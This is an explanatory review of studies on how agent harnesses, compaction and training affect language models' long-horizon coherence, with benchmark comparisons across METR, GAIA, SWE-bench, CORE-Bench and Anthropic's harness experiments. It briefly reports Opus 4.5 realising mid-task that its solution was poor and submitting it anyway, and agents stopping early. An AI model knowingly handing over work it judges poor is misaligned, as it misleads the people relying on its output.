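In *Training Composer for longer horizons*, Cassano and Rush describe how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, inside the company's own harness. As in CompactionRL, practice runs include compaction, and the reward for the finished task also applies to the summaries the model wrote during the run.

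They compared this with compaction that used a carefully tuned prompt thousands of tokens long. The trained model needed little more than a request to summarise the conversation. On Cursor's internal benchmark, its summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens instead of more than 5,000, and it halved the errors caused by compaction.

*JoMoHa* (2026) points out that alternating between training the model and improving the harness does not guarantee that the two will fit together. *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) found that a weak model could lose its fit with a harness tuned to it when it was then trained to imitate a stronger model's complete runs. Correcting the weak model at points it had reached by itself avoided the problem.

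### ClawGym II

Song, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGym II*, trained small open models through two existing harnesses, OpenClaw and Claude Code, without changing either harness. One round of training works as follows:

1. The system creates an isolated workspace containing the files for a task and starts the harness there.
2. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with an action, such as editing a file. A program between the two records the exact tokens.
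3. The harness carries out the action, which changes the workspace. It also updates the context, sometimes by compaction, and sends the model the result.
4. The model and harness repeat this exchange until the run ends. A grader then inspects the final workspace and gives the whole run one reward, using automatic checks and, for some tasks, another model's judgement.
5. The training program reconstructs the run from the recorded calls and adjusts the weights. In one version, it compares eight runs of the same task and makes the actions in the better ones more likely.
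6. The updated model starts the next round.

The model therefore learns to act on whatever context the harness gives it. Song and colleagues excluded summary-writing calls and subagent calls from the weight updates, because a single reward at the end is weak evidence of how good those calls were. In this respect, their method teaches the model less about memory than Composer's training does.

Training raised the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's scores on ClawGym-Bench, a set of office, analysis and software tasks, by 9.98 points in OpenClaw and 14.81 in Claude Code. In both harnesses, the trained model beat a Qwen3 model without this training that had almost eight times as many parameters. The scores measure skill as well as coherence, so the gains can't be credited to coherence alone.

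A further test shows how closely the gains were tied to the harness. The researchers trained another copy in a simple agent loop with five kinds of basic tool, then ran each model in both the loop and OpenClaw.

| Model | Score in the simple loop | Score in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.7 | 45.1 |
| Trained in the simple loop | 59.9 | 50.3 |
| Trained in OpenClaw | 51.4 | 62.6 |

Training in the simple loop added 18.2 points in that loop but only 5.2 in OpenClaw, a difference of 13 points. The model trained in OpenClaw gained 17.5 points in OpenClaw and 9.7 in the loop, though 7.5 of the 17.5 came from a short stage of learning from example runs. Each model learned something general, along with habits that helped mainly in the harness where it had trained.

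That dependence may be avoidable. When Song and colleagues trained one model jointly in OpenClaw and Claude Code, it matched or slightly beat the models trained in only one.

CompactionRL found an interaction between training and compaction that bears more directly on long work. Before further training, turning on compaction raised the SWE-bench Verified score of a small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, from 47.3% to 50.5%. After ordinary reinforcement learning without compaction, turning it on lowered the score from 52.5% to 48.2%. Training with compaction brought the score to 56.0%. The larger GLM-4.5-Air gained from compaction after either kind of training, but it scored highest, at 66.4%, when it had been trained both to work with compaction and to write the summaries.

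### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) announced the company's first model "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows". The model does this through compaction, which Codex repeats automatically for as long as the task requires. OpenAI reported seeing the model work on tasks for more than 24 hours. The announcement doesn't explain how the training worked or whether it rewarded good summaries.

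The trained ability still depends on software. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) says compaction "requires scaffolding" before the model can use several context windows.

METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. GPT-5's had been 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR judged the improvement to be on trend. The model failed all five attempts at each of two software projects that METR thought would take a person more than 20 hours. Training across context windows therefore did not produce a visible jump in these results. They are compatible with OpenAI's report of day-long runs, because a time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model can keep running.

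METR obtained its estimate with its own harness. It also tried the Codex harness and a simple one with automatic compaction, and both seemed to do worse. In Codex, the estimated time horizon was below an hour, even though OpenAI had trained the model to work in that harness. METR could not run exactly the same tasks in each harness, and it suspected that Codex was designed for somewhat different work. *Finding the Right Fit* found that whether a model does well in its own developer's harness depends on the task.

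Evidence on compaction was mixed. OpenAI said the model did better on long cybersecurity tests because it could work across several context windows, up to ten in these tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, reran its longer tasks with compaction on. Performance improved slightly overall but fell in some settings. Another outside evaluator, Irregular, had little time to experiment with compaction and found the model's cybersecurity skills similar to GPT-5's or slightly weaker.

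METR's tests leave the two-by-two grid incomplete. They compare two models in METR's harness and roughly compare three harnesses with the newer model. To measure an interaction between model and harness, METR would also have had to run the older model, GPT-5, in the other harnesses on the same tasks.

### Whether either part can take the credit

One objection to these comparisons is that people never use a model without a harness, so dividing the credit is artificial. Zhang and colleagues agree that this is true of products in use, but reply that anyone comparing models still has to separate out the model's contribution. This is possible even when the model and harness are developed together. Song and colleagues' models were trained in particular harnesses, and swapping the harnesses still showed which gains carried over.

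Credit is harder to assign when a behaviour moves between the harness and the model. *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* calls the boundary "porous", because training can absorb behaviour that a harness first introduced. For example, Composer's trained summaries did the same job as Cursor's long summarising prompt. In a grid run after such a change, the behaviour would be attributed to the new model, even if engineers had first developed it in software. The grid shows what would happen if someone swapped a part today, but it doesn't show where the idea came from.

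The result also depends on which models and harnesses the analysis includes. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses. Removing one model from the analysis reduced the estimated interaction between GLM-5.3-Flash and the Goose harness from 4.6 points to 1.9.

Testing the old model in the new harness shows whether software alone could make an existing model much more coherent. In the invented example, the new harness accounts for only 10 of the 35 points, and the rest requires the new model. A company that tests only the new model and harness together does not learn how much the harness would have improved the old model.

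## How much a change of harness moves the same model

Several research groups have kept a model's weights fixed and changed only the harness. In some comparisons the score hardly changed, and in one it nearly doubled. Most of the large effects appeared when one harness suited the model badly or could not handle a full context window.

### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

METR takes most of its time-horizon measurements with two general-purpose harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. Some people suspect this understates what models can do, because so much work has gone into making Claude Code and Codex good at software engineering. In February 2026, METR compared Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with Opus 4.5 in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe.

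- ReAct is the basic agent loop.
- Triframe deliberates before every action. An adviser subagent suggests a strategy, several actor subagents propose actions in parallel, and several raters compare the proposals. The harness carries out only the highest-rated one.
- Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, with a more sophisticated tool for editing files.
- Claude Code is also a simple loop, but the main agent can start subagents to search code or plan the next steps.

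Claude Code and Codex also have much longer prompts, which tell the model to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI optimised these harnesses for their own models, whereas METR has not tuned ReAct or Triframe to any one company's models.

METR compared the results by bootstrapping. It drew many random samples of the real results, in which some results appeared several times and others not at all, and recalculated both time horizons for each sample. Claude Code had the longer time horizon in 50.7% of these samples, and Codex in 14.5%.

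A figure near 50% means that the data favour neither harness. Codex did worse than Triframe in about six samples out of seven, which is some evidence against it, but chance could easily produce that result. A difference is usually considered significant only if the figure is below 2.5% or above 97.5%. These percentages don't measure the size of a difference. METR's time horizons have wide margins of error, so the test could have missed a moderate advantage for either harness.

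METR gave Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 a budget of 16 million, regardless of harness. Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by the end of the budget, so METR repeated that measurement with 32 million tokens and found that the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

METR also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which may be much better at using the Codex harness. METR doubted that switching to GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon. Its adaptations of the two products, which people normally use interactively, were rough. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, though no user was present. METR thought that prompts discouraging the agent from giving up early might bring moderate gains.

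METR describes a failure of coherence in which Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, realised only at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR suggests that the model may be reluctant to untick items on a list. A to-do list can therefore keep an agent following a plan it should abandon.

METR had also found no major improvements in earlier trials of commercial harnesses with Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. However, preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 did better in Triframe. The choice of harness may therefore matter for a particular model even if commercial harnesses have no general advantage.

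### A gap of up to 28 points on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found much larger differences. The study was pre-registered, which means that Starace published the hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting the data. GAIA is a set of questions for general-purpose assistants that require web browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Five models tried 53 questions at Level 1 and 86 harder ones at Level 2, three times each, in three harnesses:

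- ReAct, in the standard version for this benchmark.
- Planner-Actor-Rater, which Starace modelled loosely on Triframe. A planner writes the next steps, an actor carries them out with tools, and a rater accepts the answer or sends it back.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes one plan without using tools and then follows it in a fresh prompt.

Opus 4.7 had the largest gap, at Level 2, where it scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in Planner-Actor-Rater. But the 84% leaves out 43 of the 258 Planner-Actor-Rater attempts, which failed after Anthropic's service returned an error code that the standard software did not recognise. The fault affected only Anthropic's models, and only in the two planning harnesses.

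The table gives differences at Level 2, in percentage points.

| Model | Best minus worst harness, errors counted as wrong | Best minus worst harness, errors left out | Between the two planning harnesses, errors left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 14.0 | 27.9 | 1.3 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 9.7 | 22.1 | 3.5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 20.2 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.7 | 16.7 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 4.3 |

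Counting the failed attempts as wrong halves the gap for Opus, to 14 points. Leaving them out assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the rest. That may overestimate their success rate, because the fault arose after compaction had removed earlier web addresses from the context. Those runs were probably longer than average, and perhaps the questions were harder.

The harnesses also differed in their tools: ReAct kept its default web browser, while the two planning harnesses had the same web search and text editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore tests the tools and the loop together. Opus's scores on the two planning harnesses differed by only 1.3 points. Its large gain over ReAct could have come from the search tool or from the written plan that both planning harnesses provide.

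The structure of the loop clearly mattered for Haiku, whose result is easier to interpret. With the same tools, it scored 26 points higher in Planner-Actor-Rater than in planner-then-executor, or 20 points higher if errors count as wrong.

Starace predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the harness, then rejected the prediction. The harness's effect varied between models, but Opus gained the most from the planning harnesses at Level 2. But the rejection depends heavily on comparisons with ReAct, which had different tools. When the harnesses had the same tools, Haiku, the weakest of the five models, was the most sensitive.

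Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. The best of three scores minus the worst can never be negative, so random variation alone produces a gap. No two harnesses differed significantly for GPT-5.5.

Starace also ran every model with reasoning switched off to control costs, although the registered plan called for it to be on. A separate planning step probably helps more when the model can't reason before it acts, so the gaps could be smaller in normal use.

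The study also measured how often agents recovered after a tool call went wrong, which is closer to coherence than accuracy is. Among Level 2 attempts where this happened, 38% still reached the right answer in ReAct, compared with 57% in Planner-Actor-Rater and 51% in planner-then-executor. A rater may catch an error, or a written plan may remain usable after one failed step, but Starace did not test either explanation.

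### Similar scores at very different cost

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, an ICML workshop paper, Vats and Golev (2026) compared three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. They ran each of two models once per task in each harness.

| Harness | Solved by Qwen 3.6 Plus | Solved by MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
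| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

With the same model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses. One task is worth two points, and even the largest difference had a 95% interval of 0 to 18 points. Tokens per solved task, counting tokens spent on failures, differed by a factor of about 40.

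Part of that factor may come from how the harnesses count tokens. Goose took about 18 turns per task with Qwen, so its total is roughly 750 tokens per turn, which is very little for a harness that must send instructions, tool descriptions and history with each call. The same calculation gives about 26,000 for OpenCode. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting among the likely causes, though they consider the overall gap robust. OpenHands and OpenCode report tokens the same way, and their counts differ by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.8.

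The harness also affected how runs failed, in similar ways for both models. Goose tended to stop when it was stuck. OpenHands was more likely to submit a wrong solution or run out of turns, while OpenCode was more likely to run out of time. An agent's tendency to give up early may therefore come from its harness, even if switching harnesses hardly changes the pass rate.

Vats and Golev could not tell whether their 8-point difference exceeded the normal variation between runs. Models choose their output partly at random, so the same model in the same harness solves a somewhat different set of tasks each time. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured this variation. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool runs shell commands, and then repeated many of the runs unchanged.

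On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a rerun typically reversed the result of 13% of tasks, from pass to fail or vice versa. Changing the harness also reversed 13%, while changing the model reversed 26%. The harnesses' average scores across the seven models differed by at most 1.5 points.

However, Liu and Han calculate that with 45 tasks, a comparison of two single runs would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. They therefore ran four of the models on 445 more tasks, and the data ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of the 12 comparisons between harnesses.

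Some models were exceptions. OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it does not prompt the model to continue when a reply reaches the length limit. Of the 34 runs that ended this way, 33 failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks, but the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

Choosing a harness to suit each model may bring modest gains. *Harness-Bench* picked the best harness for each model on one set of tasks, then tested those choices on other tasks. The share of tasks completed in full rose by 2.5 to 2.7 points compared with using one harness for every model.

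Costs also varied more than scores in Liu and Han's study, but by much less than a factor of 40. The most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest with Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, and three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash.

### How Claude Code nearly doubled a score on CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published papers using their code and data. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team ran Opus 4.5 in a standard harness called CORE-Agent and reported a score of 42%. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then got much better results from the same model in Claude Code. The team checked his results and announced in December 2025 that *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

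The change of harness raised the score from 42% to 78%. Carlini had also found errors in the grading. After checking the answers by hand, the team marked eight more tasks as correct and removed one that was impossible because its data were no longer online, which raised the score to 95%. The fair comparison between the harnesses is still 42% to 78%, because the corrections might have raised the CORE-Agent score as well.

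The effect differed for other models. Sonnet 4.5 rose from 44% in CORE-Agent to 62% in Claude Code, and Sonnet 4 rose from 33% to 47%, but Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points lower in Claude Code.

The team was unsure why. The Claude 4.5 models may be better tuned to Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. Either would explain why Opus 4.5 scored 9 points lower than its predecessor, Opus 4.1, in the original CORE-Agent results. CORE-Agent probably suited Opus 4.5 badly, which would account for part of the 36-point difference.

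### Why the results differ

The gain from a harness depends on what it replaces. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and found that most harnesses built for a particular benchmark beat a general-purpose one. They caution that their results are relative to that baseline; many of the harnesses would have shown far larger gains over one with no tools.

Even a good harness can be a poor baseline for tasks it wasn't designed for. *AutoLab* (2026) tested agents on long optimisation tasks and found that models in mini-SWE-agent tended to submit their work too early, because the harness was designed mainly for short code fixes. The researchers had to add a prompt that encouraged persistence. In another study, which Liu and Han cite, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

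On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the typical model scored 13.6 points higher with its best harness than with its worst, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). These scores come from separate leaderboard entries, which may differ in more than the harness. For instance, two entries for Opus 4.6 had median inputs of 755,000 and 79,400 tokens, and the one with the larger input timed out less than half as often.

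A larger budget helps only if the agent was running into a limit. METR quadrupled the budget for Claude Code and saw little change, probably because most runs had already succeeded or failed for other reasons.

The harness's effect also depends on the type of task. *MedicalHarness* ran five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks. On average, the choice of model accounted for 58% of the variation in results, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for 12% and differences between reruns for 18%. The exception was the tasks that tested memory, where, among the three main models, the harness explained more of the variation than the model did.

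How much a change of harness affects the same model depends most clearly on whether the task outgrows the context window. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four models with context windows of different sizes. One version of their harness ended the run when the window was full. Four others made room by shortening old tool outputs, summarising the history or combining such methods. The table gives the average percentage-point gain from making room.

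| Context window | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 35.7 | 9.5 |
| 64,000 tokens | 15.9 | 7.5 |
| 96,000 tokens | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| 128,000 tokens | 2.7 | 2.8 |

On SWE-bench, 79% of the unmanaged runs overflowed the smallest window and 9% overflowed the largest, so managing the context helped less as the window grew. It let agents work for longer without much changing how they worked. Storing the removed text so that the model could retrieve it made no overall difference, because most models almost never retrieved it. GrepMem's log helped far more in tests that required exact details from the removed text, which suggests that fixing a bug seldom depends on such details.

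*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) found the same pattern with a package that shortens old tool outputs and warns the model when it repeats itself. The table shows how many of the 169 tasks Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved.

| Context window | Without the package | With the package |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 | 101 |

In the smallest context window, the package recovered about half of the model's drop in score from the largest window. It also raised the scores of three other open models at that size, in one case from 22 tasks to 53. Part of the gain came from extra work, since agents with the package took about twice as many turns in the smallest window, where agents without it often stopped when the window filled. Lewis ran each task only once per condition.

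These are large effects with the weights unchanged, but most production harnesses already include some form of compaction. Liu and Han's minimal harness has none, and with Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of its 45 runs on the hard tasks overflowed the context window, compared with at most one in each of the other two harnesses. Its pass rate was still similar because the other harnesses also failed most of those tasks.

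A harness that gives a model memory it does not need may provide no benefit or do harm, as Khanal and colleagues found with their scratchpad. Small differences between harnesses on short tasks are therefore little evidence of what a harness can do for work that fills the context window many times.

### Which comparisons test long-horizon coherence

Most of these studies used short tasks, whatever the size of the effect they found.

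| Comparison | Length of the work | Test of long-horizon coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Starace | About two minutes per attempt at Level 2, on average | No |
| Lewis | At most eight minutes per attempt | No, though it tests a full context window |
| Vats and Golev | At most 15 minutes per attempt | No |
| CORE-Bench | Papers whose code runs in under 45 minutes | Only slightly |
| Liu and Han, hard tasks | Rated at an hour or more | Partly |
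| METR | From short tasks to ones that take people many hours | Yes, mixed with skill |
| Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores* | Between two and 12 hours of agent time | Yes, mixed with skill |

The two largest effects, on GAIA and CORE-Bench, are therefore weak evidence about coherence. An agent that answers a question in two minutes has little time to lose track of its goal. Its harness may help by providing a better search tool or checking the answer's format.

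METR's comparison is more relevant because its tasks require coherence. But it provides the least evidence about very long tasks, where coherence matters most, because its suite has few of them.

The most direct test is by Li, Yang and colleagues, who ran seven models in Claude Code on 36 tasks from *AutoLab*, with three runs per task. In these tasks, an agent repeatedly changes a program or a model, runs experiments and decides what to try next. The researchers also tested GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7-Code in the harnesses built by each model's developer. Both models became more consistent from run to run, but their best scores and the ranking of the models did not change materially.

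That gain in consistency could matter because an agent with a week-long job may get only one attempt. A harness that makes good runs more common would help even if it never improved the best one. The strongest and weakest of the seven models were 0.237 apart on average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.122 apart on their best runs. Weaker models could often find a good solution but did so less reliably.

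Other long comparisons are mixed. Changing the set-up had little effect on GPT-5.5's average score in *EdgeBench*'s 12-hour runs, but Ma and colleagues raised Qwen's success rate on WeaveBench by 29 points compared with plain Claude Code.

None of these studies can show how much better future harnesses might be. Gundlach and colleagues say their data are too limited to estimate the room for improvement. Some evidence suggests that routine engineering adds little. In a study that Liu and Han cite, 35 consecutive releases of one harness brought no significant gain with a fixed model, while token use nearly doubled.

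## Whether stronger models need less help from the harness

If long-horizon coherence comes mostly from training, each new generation of models should make some part of the harness unnecessary. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) is the most detailed record of this happening. In it, the engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran describes adding and removing parts of a harness across three models.

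### Anthropic's harness across three models

Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached its perceived context limit. Context resets stopped this behavior, which Anthropic calls "context anxiety", but compaction did not. Rajasekaran considered resets essential for Sonnet 4.5, though they made the harness slower, more complicated and more expensive.

Opus 4.5 had largely lost the habit. Rajasekaran therefore dropped the resets and let the agents work in one continuous session with automatic compaction. He also went beyond Anthropic's earlier two-agent design and divided the work among three agents:

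- The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification.
- The generator builds the app in sprints, one feature at a time.
- The evaluator operates the running app through a browser, as a user would, and grades each sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below a fixed minimum, the sprint fails and the generator receives a report of the faults.

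Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator agree on a contract that states what the generator will build and how the evaluator will test it.

Rajasekaran asked Opus 4.5 to build a program for making retro video games, once with this harness and once as a single agent. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness took six hours and cost $200.

The single agent's program looked plausible, but characters in the games did not respond to the controls. With the harness, the planner expanded the one-sentence request into 16 features, and Rajasekaran could play the game he made, although he got stuck at a wall too high to jump. The evaluator caught many smaller faults, such as a fill tool that placed tiles only at the two ends of a drag. The two runs had very different budgets, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra work rather than from how the harness organised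 it.

He then tried to simplify the harness by removing a lot at once, but the results got worse and he couldn't tell which parts had mattered, so he switched to removing one part at a time. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 during this work, and with the new model he removed the sprints and had the evaluator check the app only after a complete build.

He tested the simpler harness by requesting a music-production program that runs in a browser.

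| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 min | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 h 7 min | $71.08 |
| First evaluation | 8.8 min | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 h 2 min | $36.89 |
| Second evaluation | 6.8 min | $3.09 |
| Third build | 10.9 min | $5.88 |
| Third evaluation | 9.6 min | $4.06 |
| Total | 3 h 50 min | $124.70 |

The generator worked coherently for more than two hours in the first build, without the sprints that Opus 4.5 had needed.

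The planner still helped. Without it, the generator started building straight away and produced an app with fewer features. The evaluator also found serious gaps. After the first build, users could not move audio clips along the timeline, and after the second, the record button did not capture any sound. The three evaluations cost about $10, and the two further builds cost about $43.

The evaluator was worth this expense when the work was at the edge of what the generator could do alone. With Opus 4.5, this was true of the apps as a whole, and the evaluator caught important faults throughout. Opus 4.6 could do more of the work reliably, so it needed the evaluator only for the parts that were still at the edge of its ability.

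Rajasekaran concludes that as models improve, the range of interesting harness designs shifts rather than shrinks. Developers can remove the parts that a new model no longer needs and add others that let it attempt harder work.

The evidence that the newer model needed less help is one developer's experience with both models, not a controlled comparison. He describes a single run of each app, judged largely by his own use of it, and the task changed along with the model. He doesn't report how Opus 4.5 would have done on the music program without sprints, or how Opus 4.6 would have done alone.

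### Needing help and benefiting from it

Anthropic also removed more than 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its main commercial harness, for its more advanced models, according to its article *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026).

Stronger models may benefit more from a harness even if they need it less. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports results for three models using compaction on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions. Sonnet 4.5, the weakest of the three, scored 43% regardless of its compaction budget, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same setup. The stronger models were probably also better at searching, so compaction can't explain the whole difference.

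Notes files show a similar pattern. Anthropic had its models play a Pokémon game with a folder for notes. After 14,000 steps, Sonnet 3.5 had got no further than the second town. Its folder held 31 files, including two with nearly the same facts about caterpillar Pokémon. By the same point, Opus 4.6 had won three gym badges and written ten organised files, including one of lessons from its own failures. The models also differed in skill at the game, but a folder of near-duplicates is of little use to any player.

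### The shrinking spread on SWE-bench

Harnesses seem to be becoming less important in public results on SWE-bench Verified. In the June 2026 survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores range from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness. The scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 in publicly available harnesses range only from 73.2% to 77.6%.

Both ranges mix different models. Opus 4 scored 67.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 73.2% in a harness with more tools, a spread of 5.6 points. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% and 77.6% in two public harnesses, but Anthropic reported 80.9% with its own harness.

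The lowest score, 33.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, comes from an entry dated June 2024. The survey's other entries for that model use the October 2024 version where they list a version, so the low score probably belongs to an earlier one. Without it, the scores range from 49.0% to 53.6%, a spread of 4.6 points, which is almost the same as the 4.4 points for the two Opus models.

A harness that fixes the same share of failures also adds fewer points when the model's score is already high. Fixing a fifth of failures adds 13 points if the model starts at 35%, but only 5 if it starts at 75%.

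Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, avoid mixing models by comparing leaderboard entries for the same one. The table shows how much each harness gained over mini-SWE-agent, then expresses that gain as a share of the tasks that mini-SWE-agent failed. ("Tools" is the harness that the survey lists as SWE-agent with tools.)

| Harness | Model | Gain in points | Share of failures |
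|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.6 | 20% |
| SWE-agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.1 | 12% |
| OpenHands | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.6 | 29% |
| OpenHands | Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.5 | 16% |
| Tools | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.4 | 22% |
| Tools | Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5 | 21% |
| Tools | Claude Opus 4 | 5.6 | 17% |

The gains in points fall by about half or more. The shares fall too, but only slightly for Tools, one of the three harnesses. Scores near the ceiling therefore explain part of the shrinkage, and most of it for Tools.

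Newer models' scores also vary widely between entries on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, where the survey found a spread of 13.7 points for GPT-5.3-Codex, 18.4 for Opus 4.6 and 20.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The entries may differ in budget and settings as well as harness, but they don't suggest that stronger models had stopped depending on the harness. Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend on it less also failed on GAIA.

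### The same harnesses on easier and harder work

Hu and colleagues also ran their own experiments, comparing the minimal mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode, a full commercial-style harness, on five Qwen and five DeepSeek models.

On 300 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead fell from 6 percentage points (18 tasks) with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 (8 tasks) with the strongest. This drop could be due to chance. Liu and Han calculated that even a test with 445 tasks can reliably detect only differences of at least about 5 points.

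The DeepSeek models followed a different pattern. OpenCode did little for the weakest model, helped the middle ones more, and made almost no difference to the strongest. That model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 34.3% with OpenCode and 33.7% without it. Both scores are far below the maximum, so a ceiling effect can't explain why the gain disappeared.

*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) found the same rise and fall in gains when different models used improved harnesses. On software tasks, Qwen3-32B gained 4.4 points, the larger Qwen3-235B gained 19.3 and Opus 4.6 gained 2.6. Weak models often failed to follow the harness's instructions. Opus 4.6 already solved many of the tasks, so it had less room to improve.

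Hu and colleagues found a different pattern on ProgramBench, a harder benchmark in which the agent rebuilds an entire program from scratch, using the working original as a reference. In a sample of 70 tasks, only the newest models consistently did better with OpenCode. On the full set of 200, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.1 in mini-SWE-agent and 52.5 in OpenCode, a gain of 7.4 points, though it had gained almost nothing on bug fixing. Qwen3.7-Max gained nearly 9 points.

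To find out which parts helped, the researchers added them to mini-SWE-agent one at a time.

| Part added | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Subagents for studying the original, comparing results and reviewing the work | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| Tools for finding, reading and editing files | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| Context compression | −4.9 | −3.9 |

The subagents did much the same job as Rajasekaran's evaluator, and they improved results on work that the model could not do reliably alone. They made agents less likely to test the original program endlessly without covering its main functions, or to test it a few times and assume they understood the rest. In one task, the agent in mini-SWE-agent ran the original three times before writing its own version, which passed 62% of the tests. With all the parts combined, the agent ran the original 45 times, and its version passed 75%.

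Context compression may have removed requirements that the agent still needed. Agents with compression also took 41% fewer steps with Qwen and 62% fewer with DeepSeek, so they may have stopped too soon. All the models ran with reasoning switched off, and each ProgramBench run had a limit of 300 steps instead of the usual 1,000. Both settings could have changed how much the harness helped.

### The strongest models of late 2026

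By late 2026, the strongest models often did about as well in a basic harness as in a sophisticated one. On 391 of the easier SWE-bench tasks, Opus 5.5 scored between 93.1% and 95.1% in the three harnesses Liu and Han tested, which left little room for improvement. On the 45 hardest tasks, it solved 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

In *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, the blogger micjm (2026) examined results that the company Ramp published for 13 models. Ramp ran each model in its developer's harness and in a generic one with only a command-line tool. The table shows six of the models, with their scores on a general index of model intelligence.

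| Model | Intelligence index | Own harness | Generic harness | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |

More capable models tended to lose less in the generic harness. The trend accounts for about 30% of the variation in losses between models and narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* = 0.051). GPT-6.1 Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8, although their intelligence scores are almost the same, so something other than general ability matters too, possibly how closely a developer trained the model to fit the developer's own harness.

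*PLE* (2026), a hard engineering exam with 85 tasks, shows no trend toward stronger models needing less help from the harness. It ran most models in seven harnesses, three times each. Across harnesses, the score of the weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, varied by 0.9 points, and that of the strongest, Opus 5.5, by 3.3. Gemini 4 Argon's score varied by 12.1 points, mainly because it did badly in OpenHands, and by 4.8 without that harness. A bad match between one model and one harness had a larger effect than any general difference between strong and weak models.

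An average can also hide effects that depend on the task. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) tested Opus 4.8 on 80 tasks, and it scored 48.8% in Anthropic's own harness and 50.0% in a neutral one. But Anthropic's harness was 9 points behind on work in existing code and almost 24 points ahead on programming-contest problems. Arjmandi divided the tasks this way after seeing the results, and only 19 were contest problems, so the pattern needs a separate test.

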